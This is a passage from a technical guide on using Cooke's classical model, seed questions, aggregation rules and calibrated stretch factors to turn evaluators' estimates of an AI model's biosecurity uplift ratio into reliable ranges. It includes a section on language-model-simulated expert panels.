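The calibration score does little to discourage very wide ranges. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, still scores 0.55. Cooke's method therefore also includes an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are.

To calculate it, the analyst sets a background range for each question. This normally runs from the experts' lowest value to their highest, stretched to include the true answer if necessary and then extended by 10% at each end. For a percentage, it can be 0 to 100. The analyst then compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the background range, using the same formula as before. The expert's probability for each bin replaces s, and the share of the background range that the bin covers replaces p.

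An expert who gives 30%, 50% and 70% as the three points for a success rate divides the scale into bins of 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and gets an information score of 0.55. Points of 40%, 50% and 60% give a score of about 1.15. Points of 15%, 17% and 75%, one of Hanea and Nane's examples, give about the same score, because they put 45% of the probability between 15% and 17%. The score therefore depends on more than the width of the range. An expert's overall information score is the average over all the seed questions.

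An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Someone who answers 1%, 50% and 99% to every question has an information score of about 0.08 and, with ten questions, a calibration score of at most 0.55, for a product of about 0.05. Another expert answers 30%, 50% and 70%, and one true value falls below the range, four fall between 30% and 50%, four between 50% and 70%, and one above. That expert's product is 0.46, so the expert with the very wide ranges gets about a tenth as much weight.

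Very narrow ranges usually do even worse. Halving the 30% to 70% ranges would roughly double the information score, but if it changed the counts from 1, 4, 4 and 1 to 3, 2, 2 and 3, the calibration score would fall by a factor of more than 400. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes calibration as a fast function and information as a slow one, and says calibration should dominate.

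Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Cooke included the cutoff so that, over many questions, experts would maximize their expected weight by giving their honest views. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, combines the ranges of the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cutoff that gives the best combined score.

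Cooke's scoring is guaranteed to reward honesty only in the long run. On a short test, an expert can still score well by giving nine enormous ranges and one that is sure to miss. One miss in ten allows a calibration score of up to 0.68, and making the tenth range tiny could raise the average information score to about 0.6. The product of the two would be close to the honest expert's 0.46. Anyone who looked at the ten ranges would notice the trick, which is a good reason to publish them, as Cooke's rules require.

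A study of invasive species in the US Great Lakes shows how uneven the weights can be. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions, such as the size of the 2006 fish catch, and government agencies later published the correct answers. Colson and Cooke report calibration scores from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. The worst-calibrated expert gave the most concentrated distributions on the questions of interest, and the best-calibrated expert gave the least concentrated. After the cutoff, only two experts had any weight, 65% for one and 35% for the other.

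Whether or not such weights outperform equal ones, a developer can use the scores and bin counts without weighting anyone. They show which experts' ranges need correcting, and the seed answers behind them can supply the data for a stretch factor.

### Seed questions for AI evaluators

The method depends on the seed questions, which can't be general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on these, and that their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane want seed questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest, since being good at one sort of estimate may not make someone good at another. If the developer wants a ratio from its panel, at least some of the seed answers should be ratios.

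A test question can fall within an expert's field and still not test the knowledge that matters. In a study of space debris, experts estimated how many tracked particles entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, because the analysts wanted their views on debris over the following ten years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens consider this an unsuccessful choice of questions. Asking a biosecurity expert for a model's score on an obscure chemistry test could have the same problem.

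Uplift trials provide the most relevant seed questions for the running example, because they measure what the panel has to estimate. If the experts answer before a trial ends, nobody can look up the result. But trials are rare and slow, and one that ends in June can't help with a release decision in April. A single trial can supply several questions, such as what the success rate is on each task, although the answers won't be independent.

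Unpublished test scores are much easier to get. A developer runs many tests on a new model before release, and it could ask outside experts for ranges before sharing the results. Questions about test scores are less relevant, because a high score on a written test doesn't guarantee much help for novices, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed. Better questions would involve people, such as how many of twenty testers will get a usable protocol from the model in a day. The developer's own staff would need different questions, because they may already have seen the results.

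Results from earlier models are available immediately, but many are public, and an expert can remember a figure without being good at judging uncertainty. Colson and Cooke suggest using unusual combinations or subgroups of existing data. For example, the analyst could ask what share of the novices in a past trial who had taken a biology course managed to grow cells, if nobody had published that breakdown. This would test reasoning about uplift with little risk of a leak. But the reasoning would be about last year's models, which makes it less relevant as new ones improve.

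Leaks can do great damage even when nobody means to cheat, and the Australian defense study lost more than half of its experts because of them. Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator sit with each expert, in person or on a video call, when the answers already exist. Experts can work alone if none of the answers exist yet.

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, up from the eight to ten that Cooke first suggested. They also advise analysts to write the questions with one or two specialists, who then can't serve on the panel. Losing them from the panel is a serious drawback in a field as small as biosecurity. A developer could plausibly reach 20 questions by combining a few about subgroups in past trials, about ten on unpublished results from several models, and predictions for any trial under way.

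Spreading the questions over several models matters because the test assumes independent answers. If one new model is better than everyone expected, all its scores will be high, and an expert who made a single mistake will appear to have made twenty. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts whose seed answers were correlated. In the worst case, 68% of them scored below 0.05.

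The remedy is to score related questions as a smaller number of independent ones. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Suppose an evaluator's twenty answers split 0, 5, 11 and 4, for a score of 0.02. If those answers carry only as much information as twelve independent ones, the statistic falls from 9.6 to 5.8 and the score rises to 0.12, which is no longer strong evidence against the evaluator. Adding more questions of the same kind helps less and less. If the positions of every pair of answers within an expert's distributions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about fifteen independent ones.

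An expert who does well on the seed questions may still do badly on the question of interest, even when there are plenty of good seed questions. Direct evidence is scarce because the answers to questions of interest rarely become known. Colson and Cooke found that answers were available in only two of the 45 studies in an early collection, and in none of the 33 later ones. One exception was a study of Dutch office rents, where the seed questions were about average rents in large cities and the questions of interest were about an investment firm's own buildings. Those rents became known a year later, so Cooke and Goossens could score the experts on all 31 answers, and the best expert scored 0.82.

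That result is encouraging, but rents for a firm's buildings are closely related to average rents in the same market. A model's test scores are much less closely related to what novices can do in a laboratory, and even less to what real attackers would do. A poor score on relevant seed questions is therefore a good reason to distrust an evaluator's range, but a good score is weaker evidence that the range is reliable.

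### AI-simulated panels and the limits of correlation

Answering hundreds of seed questions would tire human experts but not language models, so some researchers have tested models as substitutes for human panels. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a language model play five experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. The paper is named after the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz ran the panel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and again with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

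Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on success rates from three sets of hacking tasks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, AI agents try to produce working attacks on known flaws in open-source software. The researchers hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. The correlations between the panels' estimates and the actual rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 in the first version of the paper and from 0.91 to 0.98 in a revised version.

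Cybench came out before either model's training data ended, so the researchers also checked whether the models were remembering its results. When asked to recall the results from memory alone, GPT-5.1 had an average error of 18.9 percentage points and Opus 4.1 had 13.4. When the models were shown the other agents' results, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points. The estimates were also nearly as accurate for agents whose results had appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory probably explains little of this accuracy.

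A high correlation doesn't show that a panel's ranges are wide enough, because correlation compares only the central estimates with the actual results. Suppose a panel predicts success rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the actual rates are 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The correlation is 1, but if each range extends 5 points either way, none contains the actual rate. If each extended 15 points either way, all would, and the correlation would still be 1.

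In the revised version of Lorenz and Fritz's paper, the simulated experts' ranges contained the actual rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, despite correlations above 0.9. The models ranked the agents well and came close to most of the rates, but their ranges were too narrow. A developer that wants to use simulated experts should score their ranges as it would score a person's. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recommends at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models and found that a small set of seed questions was already useful and that more questions made the estimates for each subject steadier.

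Simulated panels that predict test scores well can also differ widely on other questions. Lorenz and Fritz gave their panels the questions that human experts had answered in the ransomware study, including how many gangs would carry out such attacks, given a baseline of ten without AI. For the most capable model described, the human experts' median was 30 gangs, the GPT-5.1 panel's was 27, and the Opus 4.1 panel's was 175. A developer that had tested both panels only on hacking scores would have had little reason to prefer either one, and no warning that their estimates of the number of gangs would differ more than sixfold.

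## Combining several evaluators' ranges

A developer that consults several experts usually wants a single range to compare with its threshold. Unless the experts agree on one themselves, as the panel in the running example did, an analyst has to combine their answers. The rule the analyst uses can change the width of the combined range as much as any later correction.

### Three rules applied to one disagreement

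Suppose expert A gives a 90% range of 1.2 to 2 for the uplift ratio, and expert B gives 4 to 8. A convenient assumption for ratios is that each expert's distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. Each median is then the square root of the product of the range's two ends, about 1.5 for A and 5.7 for B.

The simplest rule is to average the end points. On a ratio scale, the natural average is again the square root of the product, so the combined range runs from √(1.2 × 4), or about 2.2, to √(2 × 8), or 4. But expert A sees only about a 1% chance that the ratio is in this "90% range", and expert B sees only a 5% chance.

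The second rule is to average the distributions. For any value, the analyst averages the two experts' probabilities that the ratio is below it. The lower end of the combined range is the value where this average is 5%. B gives practically no chance to ratios that low, so the average reaches 5% where A's probability is 10%, at about 1.3. By the same reasoning, the upper end is where B gives a 10% chance of a higher ratio, at about 7.4.

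The third rule is to take the outermost values, 1.2 and 8.

| Rule | Combined range | Upper end ÷ lower end | Chance of a ratio above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the end points | 2.2 to 4 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| Average the distributions | 1.3 to 7.4 | 5.8 | 36% |
| Take the outermost values | 1.2 to 8 | 6.7 | Not defined |

With a threshold of 5, a developer that averaged the end points would feel safe, while one that averaged the distributions would see about a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. Making the first range as wide as the second would require stretching it by a factor of almost 3 on a logarithmic scale.

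The outermost values from a group of experts are hard to interpret because they don't correspond to any fixed level of confidence. Each added expert can widen the range but never narrow it, and a single expert who misread the question can set one end of it. The outermost values are still worth recording because they show what at least one expert took seriously.

Even the averaged distribution's range, "1.3 to 7.4", hides two separate opinions, because only 5% of the probability lies between 2 and 4. Before combining the two opinions, the analyst should check that A and B were answering the same question.

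### Why averaged end points come out too narrow

When an analyst averages end points, the width of the combined range doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' ranges are. If B had said 40 to 80 instead of 4 to 8, the combined range would be 6.9 to 12.6, and its upper end would still be 1.8 times its lower end.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) describes this in terms of variance. When the analyst averages the experts' distributions, the variance of the result equals the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. If the analyst instead averages the end points and the percentiles between them, the variance is never larger than the average of the experts' own variances. For A and B, the variance of the means makes up about 92% of the total variance of the log ratio, and averaging percentiles removes all of it.

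Cooke compared the rules on the seed questions from 49 expert panels. Averaged percentiles scored below 0.05 on the previous section's calibration score in 28 panels, while averaged distributions did so in only two.

The method remains popular because it is easy. An analyst can average end points without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions, and a large project that combined COVID-19 forecasts did it this way. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) defend the method in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, where they found that averaged percentiles beat averaged distributions on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. But averaging end points is most dangerous when experts disagree sharply, and economic forecasters' ranges probably overlap more than those of a biosecurity panel, because economic forecasters work from much the same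 data and make the same forecasts repeatedly.

Averaging only the experts' best guesses is no safer. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The actual number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging the medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging the distributions first.

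Adding experts may not help if they give only single numbers. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that extreme errors are so common in expert point forecasts that enlarging the panel can make the average worse. Larger and more diverse panels do help when experts give distributions.

### Weighting experts by their scores

An analyst can average distributions without weighting every expert equally. In Cooke's method, the analyst weights experts by their calibration and information scores on seed questions. These performance weights are worth using only if they improve the result enough to justify the work of writing and scoring the questions.

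*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two approaches in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them, but this was an easy test, because the analysts had set the weights using the same questions. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights on about 80% of the questions and scored the combination on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten questions. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two approaches were equally good. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

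The winning method is the one with the higher product of calibration and information scores, and performance weights had the advantage because of their information scores. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Perfect calibration would give an average of about 0.5, so neither approach did badly. But Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, and Cooke and colleagues equate a doubling with halving the width of the 90% range.

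A developer should therefore expect performance weights to narrow the combined range, but not to make it contain the true value more often. A narrower range is useful when equal weights produce one too wide to act on. It is less useful when the main worry is missing a dangerous capability, especially since two or three test questions give little evidence of how often such a narrow range will exclude the true value.

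Performance weights also help more when at least one expert is well calibrated. In studies where the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, the combined score with performance weights was typically 2.1 times the score with equal weights. In the other studies, the ratio was 1.2.

The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the method in general rather than any particular set of weights.

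Earlier researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing on fresh questions, removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the test to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls from 50% to 32%. Cooke adds in a supplement to the paper, *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*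 (2016), that many of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match the published scores for the same studies. Both objections are reasonable, though they come from the method's inventor and his coauthor.

A more independent test used forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) combined forecasts from 58 experts in eight groups. With either equal or performance-based weights, a typical group's 90% ranges contained 85% of the correct answers, compared with 77% when the researchers averaged the ranges' end points. Most versions of performance weighting gave more concentrated distributions than equal weighting. But Hemming and colleagues warn that improvement isn't guaranteed and point out that equal weighting requires no extra questions.

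Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. The critics' strongest argument would be that differences in experts' scores are mostly luck, so past scores don't predict future ones. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel to create 1,000 sets of imaginary experts. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. A developer with ten seed questions may still be unable to tell which experts are better, so equal weights are a sensible default until it has a longer record.

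### When averaged distributions are too wide

Averaging distributions can also make a range wider than it needs to be. Suppose two experts are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. One expert's overestimate will often offset the other's underestimate, so the midpoint between their best guesses is more accurate than either guess. The ideal combined range would be about 29% narrower than each expert's own.

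By contrast, an averaged distribution is at least as spread out as the experts' own distributions are on average, and any disagreement among the experts makes it wider. In this example, its 90% ranges would be too wide, containing the truth about 99% of the time. Averaging the end points would also give ranges that are too wide, containing the truth 98% of the time, because it doesn't narrow the range to reflect the more accurate center.

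*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that when experts are independent and well calibrated, taking the median of their probabilities gives better calibration than taking the mean. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, recommend choosing a method based on what is wrong with the individual ranges. Averaging distributions can help when the ranges are too narrow, and averaging percentiles can help when they are too wide.

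Experts on AI risk are much more likely to give ranges that are too narrow. Averaging their distributions widens the combined range, which offsets some of this overconfidence. This helps explain why the Australian defense experts' combined ranges did so much better than their individual ones. But averaging widens the range only to the extent that the experts disagree, and they may agree for bad reasons.

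### Shared error

Evaluators of the same model often have a lot in common. They may have read the same test results, worked for the same developer, or tried the same prompts. If the tests failed to draw out the best the model can do, everyone who relied on them will underestimate it. Their ranges will cluster, and averaging them will produce a distribution that is narrow and too low.

The table shows how much this matters for two experts whose own 90% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time, assuming their errors follow the same bell curve. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each expert's error comes from a shared source.

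| Hit rate of the combined 90% range | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the end points | 54% | 46% | 41% |
| Average the distributions | 78% | 63% | 47% |
| Take the outermost values | 82% | 69% | 52% |

Averaging two experts' distributions nearly doubles the hit rate if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second expert adds almost nothing, and even a range built from the outermost values of both experts misses about half the time.

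A bigger panel can't remove the errors that evaluators share. If every pair of *n* evaluators has the same error correlation *r*, the average of their best guesses is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are as accurate as about 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is no more accurate than two.

Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for AI evaluators. Cooke and colleagues report that Wilson and Farrow found very few experts with strongly correlated errors in older panels from other fields. That is mildly reassuring, but those panels weren't judging a new product from test results supplied by its maker. Forecasts about AI also show signs of shared error. Before the laboratory trial with novices, the virologists, the superforecasters and the trial's planners all overestimated the success rate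 with AI, so averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the error. Simulated panels are an even clearer case of shared error, since a single language model plays all the experts.

Agreement among evaluators is weak support for a narrow range if they shared their evidence. It counts for more if they used different evidence, for example if one group tested the model and another watched novices work with it. The developer needs to record what each evaluator saw to tell these cases apart.

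Ranges can be averaged first within each group of evaluators who studied the same tests, and then across groups. Suppose four of the developer's staff, who all studied the same tests, give a range of 1.5 to 3, while an outside expert who ran separate tests gives 3 to 9. If all five people count equally, the averaged distribution has an upper end of 6.5 and an 11% chance of a ratio above 5. If the two groups count equally, the upper end rises to 8 and the chance to 27%. Half the weight may be too much for one outsider, especially one with a poor record on seed questions. But treating the four staff members as independent sources of evidence is probably a worse mistake, because the developer could then make its range look more certain just by asking more employees.

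## Calculating how far to stretch a range

After combining its evaluators' answers into a range, by whatever rule, a developer has to decide how much to widen it. The quickest calculation needs only the hit rate of similar past ranges and an assumption about how far off the misses tend to be.

### From a hit rate to a factor

If an evaluator's errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth 90% of the time has to extend 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the central estimate. If the evaluator's "90%" ranges have contained the truth only half the time, they have extended only about 0.674 standard deviations to each side, and they need to be stretched by a factor of 1.645 / 0.674, or about 2.44. At a hit rate of 36%, which was typical of the Australian defense experts before their discussion, the ranges extended only 0.468 standard deviations, and the factor is about 3.5.

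In general, the stretch factor is

k = z(c) / z(h),

where c is the confidence the developer wants, h is the past hit rate, and z(c) and z(h) are the numbers of standard deviations to each side of the center that take in those shares of the curve.

The formula requires a known h, but h is rarely known. An evaluator with four hits in ten questions could plausibly have a true hit rate from 15%, which gives a factor of 8.7, to 70%, which gives a factor of 1.6.

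The formula also depends on the bell curve, and errors may follow some other curve with more very large misses. Two common alternatives are the Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, and the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation at all. The same division works for both. For the Laplace, −ln(1 − h) takes the place of z(h), and for the Cauchy, the tangent of 90° × h does. These are the factors that bring a range up to 90%:

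| Past hit rate | Bell curve | Laplace | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| 36% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |

### Why the tails matter so much

A hit rate measures how often ranges contain the true value, but not how far outside the range the misses fall. The factor needed to raise a hit rate from 50% to 90% depends on those distances, because the stretched ranges have to include most of the misses.

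If three evaluators' ranges all have a hit rate of 50% and their errors follow the three different curves, stretching the ranges by a factor of 2.44 raises the hit rate to 90% for the bell curve, 82% for the Laplace and 75% for the Cauchy. Wrongly assuming a bell curve therefore leaves the hit rate 8 to 15 percentage points short. Recovering those points takes a much larger factor, because the remaining misses are so far outside the range. The gap between the factors also grows with the confidence the developer wants. A 98% range requires a factor of 3.4 for the bell curve, 5.6 for the Laplace and 32 for the Cauchy.

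Yaniv and Foster's results fit the Cauchy column well. Their participants' 95% ranges had a hit rate of 43%. To raise that to 95%, the ranges would have to be widened by a factor of about 3.5 under a bell curve, 5.3 under a Laplace curve and 16 under a Cauchy curve. The median participant needed a factor of 17. Another group, which chose its own level of precision, had a hit rate of 55%. Widening its ranges threefold would have raised the hit rate to 80%, and fivefold to 88%. If the errors had followed a bell curve, widening the ranges threefold would have raised it to 98%.

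Professional forecasts seem to have somewhat lighter tails. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared old estimates with later, better values and divided each error by the uncertainty reported at the time. For example, physicists' 1961 estimate of the electron's mass was off by 3.3 times the standard error they reported. Across three sets of measurements in nuclear and particle physics, about 5% of the errors exceeded four reported standard deviations, which is several hundred times the share expected under a bell curve.

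Shlyakhter's explanation was that even if errors follow a bell curve when measured against the true uncertainty, people underestimate that uncertainty by a different amount each time. Mixing bell curves of many widths produces roughly exponential tails. A single number, u, describes how badly people misjudge their uncertainty, and it was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for United Nations population projections and US energy forecasts. Making the energy forecasts closer to the date didn't help, because the errors and the ranges both shrank.

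With u at 3, a 90% range would contain the truth about 45% of the time, much like the ranges in psychologists' experiments. It would have to be stretched by a factor of about 3.8 to contain the truth 90% of the time. For a 45% hit rate, the bell-curve formula gives a factor of 2.8 and the Laplace formula gives 3.9, so the Laplace column is about right for forecasts of this sort. Its factors may be slightly too small, since Shlyakhter left out errors larger than ten standard deviations.

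### Stretching the panel's range

The panel in the running example gave a 90% range of 1.5 to 4 for the uplift ratio. A ratio belongs on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 covers the same distance as going from 2 to 4. The middle of the range on that scale is the square root of 1.5 × 4, or about 2.45, which is close to the panel's central estimate of 2.5. Each end differs from this middle by a factor of 1.63. Stretching the range by a factor of 2.44 means raising 1.63 to the power of 2.44, which gives about 3.3. Dividing and multiplying 2.45 by 3.3 gives a new range of about 0.7 to 8.1.

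Applying the same factor on a plain scale gives an impossible range. The midpoint of 1.5 to 4 is 2.75 and the half-width is 1.25, so the stretched range runs from −0.3 to 5.8, but a ratio of two success rates can't be negative. The more dangerous error is that the upper end is much lower than the 8.1 from the log scale. The choice of scale can matter even when the factor is small. Stretching the range by a factor of 1.5 around 2.5 gives an upper end of 4.75 on a plain scale, which is below the developer's threshold of 5, and about 5.1 on a log scale, which is above it.

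The possible results for the panel differ enormously:

| Assumed hit rate | Bell curve | Laplace | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 to 8.1 | 0.5 to 12 | 0.1 to 54 |
| 40% | 0.5 to 11 | 0.3 to 22 | 0.03 to 174 |

Some of these values are impossible. If 4% of novices succeed without the model, for example, the ratio can't exceed 25. The developer should trim the stretched range to what the unaided success rate allows.

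The upper end stays below 5 only if the factor is less than about 1.46. To justify a factor that small, the panel would need a hit rate of at least 74% assuming a bell curve, or 79% assuming a Laplace curve. Few of the groups that psychologists have studied did that well.

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so their ranges should be stretched on a different scale, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose an expert estimates that the success rate with the model is between 5% and 25%, which are odds of 1 to 19 and 1 to 3. Stretching that range by a factor of 2.44 on the log-odds scale gives about 1.4% to 56%. Stretching the percentages directly would again make the lower end negative.

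Analysts use the same scale to correct single probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) gives a common formula, which multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another. If an evaluator gives an outcome a 5% chance, halving the log odds raises it to about 19%. The multiplier here is less than 1 because correcting an overconfident probability means moving it toward 50%.

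### Ranking a panel's own errors

A developer with enough past questions can calculate the stretch factor without guessing the shape of the error distribution. It divides each past error by the half-width of that question's range and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a 90% range and n past questions, the stretch factor is the result in position 0.9 × (n + 1), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

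This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a technique that turns a rough measure of uncertainty into ranges with a known hit rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the error divided by the uncertainty as a multiplicative correction factor. The paper is written with machine-learning models in mind, but the method makes no assumptions about where the ranges come from, so it also works on a virologist's ranges.

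Here are ten invented questions about uplift ratios, with the errors measured on a log scale:

| Range | Result | Error in half-widths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4 | 2.7 | 0.2 above |
| 2 to 8 | 3 | 0.4 below |
| 1 to 4 | 3.2 | 0.7 above |
| 1.2 to 3 | 1.25 | 0.9 below |
| 2 to 5 | 1.75 | 1.3 below |
| 1 to 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 above |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | 2.2 below |
| 1.5 to 3 | 5.2 | 2.6 above |
| 4 to 8 | 1.75 | 3.4 below |
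| 2 to 3 | 0.85 | 5.2 below |

In the last row, the center of the range is 2.45, and each end differs from it by a factor of 1.22. The result is below the center by a factor of 2.88. Dividing the logarithm of 2.88 by the logarithm of 1.22 gives about 5.2.

Four of the ten results fell inside their ranges. With ten errors ordered from smallest to largest, the place to use is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the factor is the largest error, 5.2. Stretching the panel's range by this factor gives about 0.2 to 31. Without the last question, the developer would use the ninth of nine errors, 3.4, and get about 0.5 to 13, so one bad miss more than doubles the upper end.

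The method needs at least nine questions, because with eight the formula requires a ninth error and there are only eight. With nine to 18 questions, the factor is the largest error in the record. At 19, it becomes the second-largest error.

If the past questions and the new one come from the same population, ranges built this way contain the truth at least 90% of the time. But this rate is an average over all the records a developer might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for how much the hit rate varies from one record to another. With ten questions, there is about a 35% chance that the factor gives a long-run hit rate below 90%, and an 11% chance that the rate is below 80%. They suggest using about 1,000 past cases, which typically keeps the hit rate between 88% and 92%, but no biosecurity panel will ever answer that many questions.

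The requirement of a single population is even harder to meet. Angelopoulos and Bates describe ranges that always contain the true value for one group, 90% of cases, and never for the other 10%, so the overall hit rate is exactly 90%. A developer whose record has nine questions about test scores for every one about an uplift trial could have the same problem. Its ranges could reach a 90% hit rate overall and still miss the results of the uplift trials, which are the only ones it cares about.

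Instead of multiplying the width, the developer can move both ends outward by a fixed ratio. In the invented record, the result furthest outside its range was 0.85, which is 2.35 times lower than the nearest end, 2. Dividing the panel's lower end by 2.35 and multiplying its upper end by 2.35 gives 0.6 to 9.4, far narrower than the 0.2 to 31 from multiplying the width. Both methods have the same guarantee, as long as the developer chooses one before looking at the errors. Multiplying the width makes sense when an expert's wider ranges go with larger errors, as Yaniv and Foster found. In the invented record they don't, and the largest width factor comes from a range that was much too narrow.

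### Borrowing from other experts' records

Three or four past answers per evaluator are too few for a useful ranking, but a developer may have seven evaluators, and a Bayesian model can pool their records. The model starts with a broad estimate of each evaluator's bias and updates it as answers come in.

Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, give each expert three numbers. One, called β, multiplies the median and so shifts the whole distribution. The other two are separate stretch factors for the distances from the median to the lower and upper ends:

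- corrected median = β × median
- corrected lower end = corrected median − lower factor × (median − lower end)
- corrected upper end = corrected median + upper factor × (upper end − median)

They tried this on the yearly counts of tracked objects from the space-debris study. For one expert, 18 of 26 answers fell outside the 90% ranges, when only two or three should have. The model estimated a β of 0.41, a lower factor of 2.07 and an upper factor of 7.73. For the following year, the expert had given a median of 712 and a range of 572 to 865. The correction changed the median to 335 and the range to 2 to 1,490.

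The more useful version for a developer treats the experts as members of a population, so that each expert's record helps estimate the factors for the others. It can also produce factors for someone who has never answered a seed question. When the model was fitted to the seven space-debris experts, the expected factors for such a person were about 1.83 for the lower end and 5.07 for the upper, and a range of 400 to 500 became 38 to 1,202.

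Developers can reuse the structure of this method, but they shouldn't copy those numbers. The questions were a poor test of the experts' knowledge, and every expert answered the same ones, so the seven records amount to much less than seven independent tests. The lower factor is also smaller partly because the counts couldn't go below zero, a problem that working on a log scale would avoid. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) extends the idea by letting an expert's bias depend on the true value. This would be necessary for an evaluator who overestimates small uplifts and underestimates large ones.

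All of these methods adjust experts' answers without their knowledge, which the statistician Leonard Savage objected to in 1971. If experts suspect that someone will adjust their answers, they may adjust them first, and the two sides end up "on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong reply, though they believe most experts would rather be calibrated. Shlyakhter would often prefer experts to add the allowance themselves. Failing that, the analyst should state the factor openly and apply it last, so that anyone can undo it. This seems the better practice for a safety panel. If an evaluator secretly widens a range by a factor of 3 and the developer then stretches it by another factor of 3, neither will know why the result is useless.

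### When to shift, and when to treat each side separately

If nearly all past results fell on the same side of the central estimates, stretching alone makes the range wider than it needs to be. Suppose ten past ranges were all about as wide as the panel's, and every result was higher than its central estimate, by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2. To cover the largest miss, the panel's range has to be stretched by a factor of 2.8, which makes it 0.6 to 9.8. The lower part of that range is included only because stretching extends both ends equally, since no past result was below its central estimate.

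Doubling the central estimate first, from 2.45 to 4.9, leaves smaller errors to cover. The worst result is then twice as high as the shifted estimate, so a factor of 1.4 is enough, and the range becomes 2.4 to 9.8. A developer that calculates the factor from the original errors and then also shifts the range corrects for the same mistake twice.

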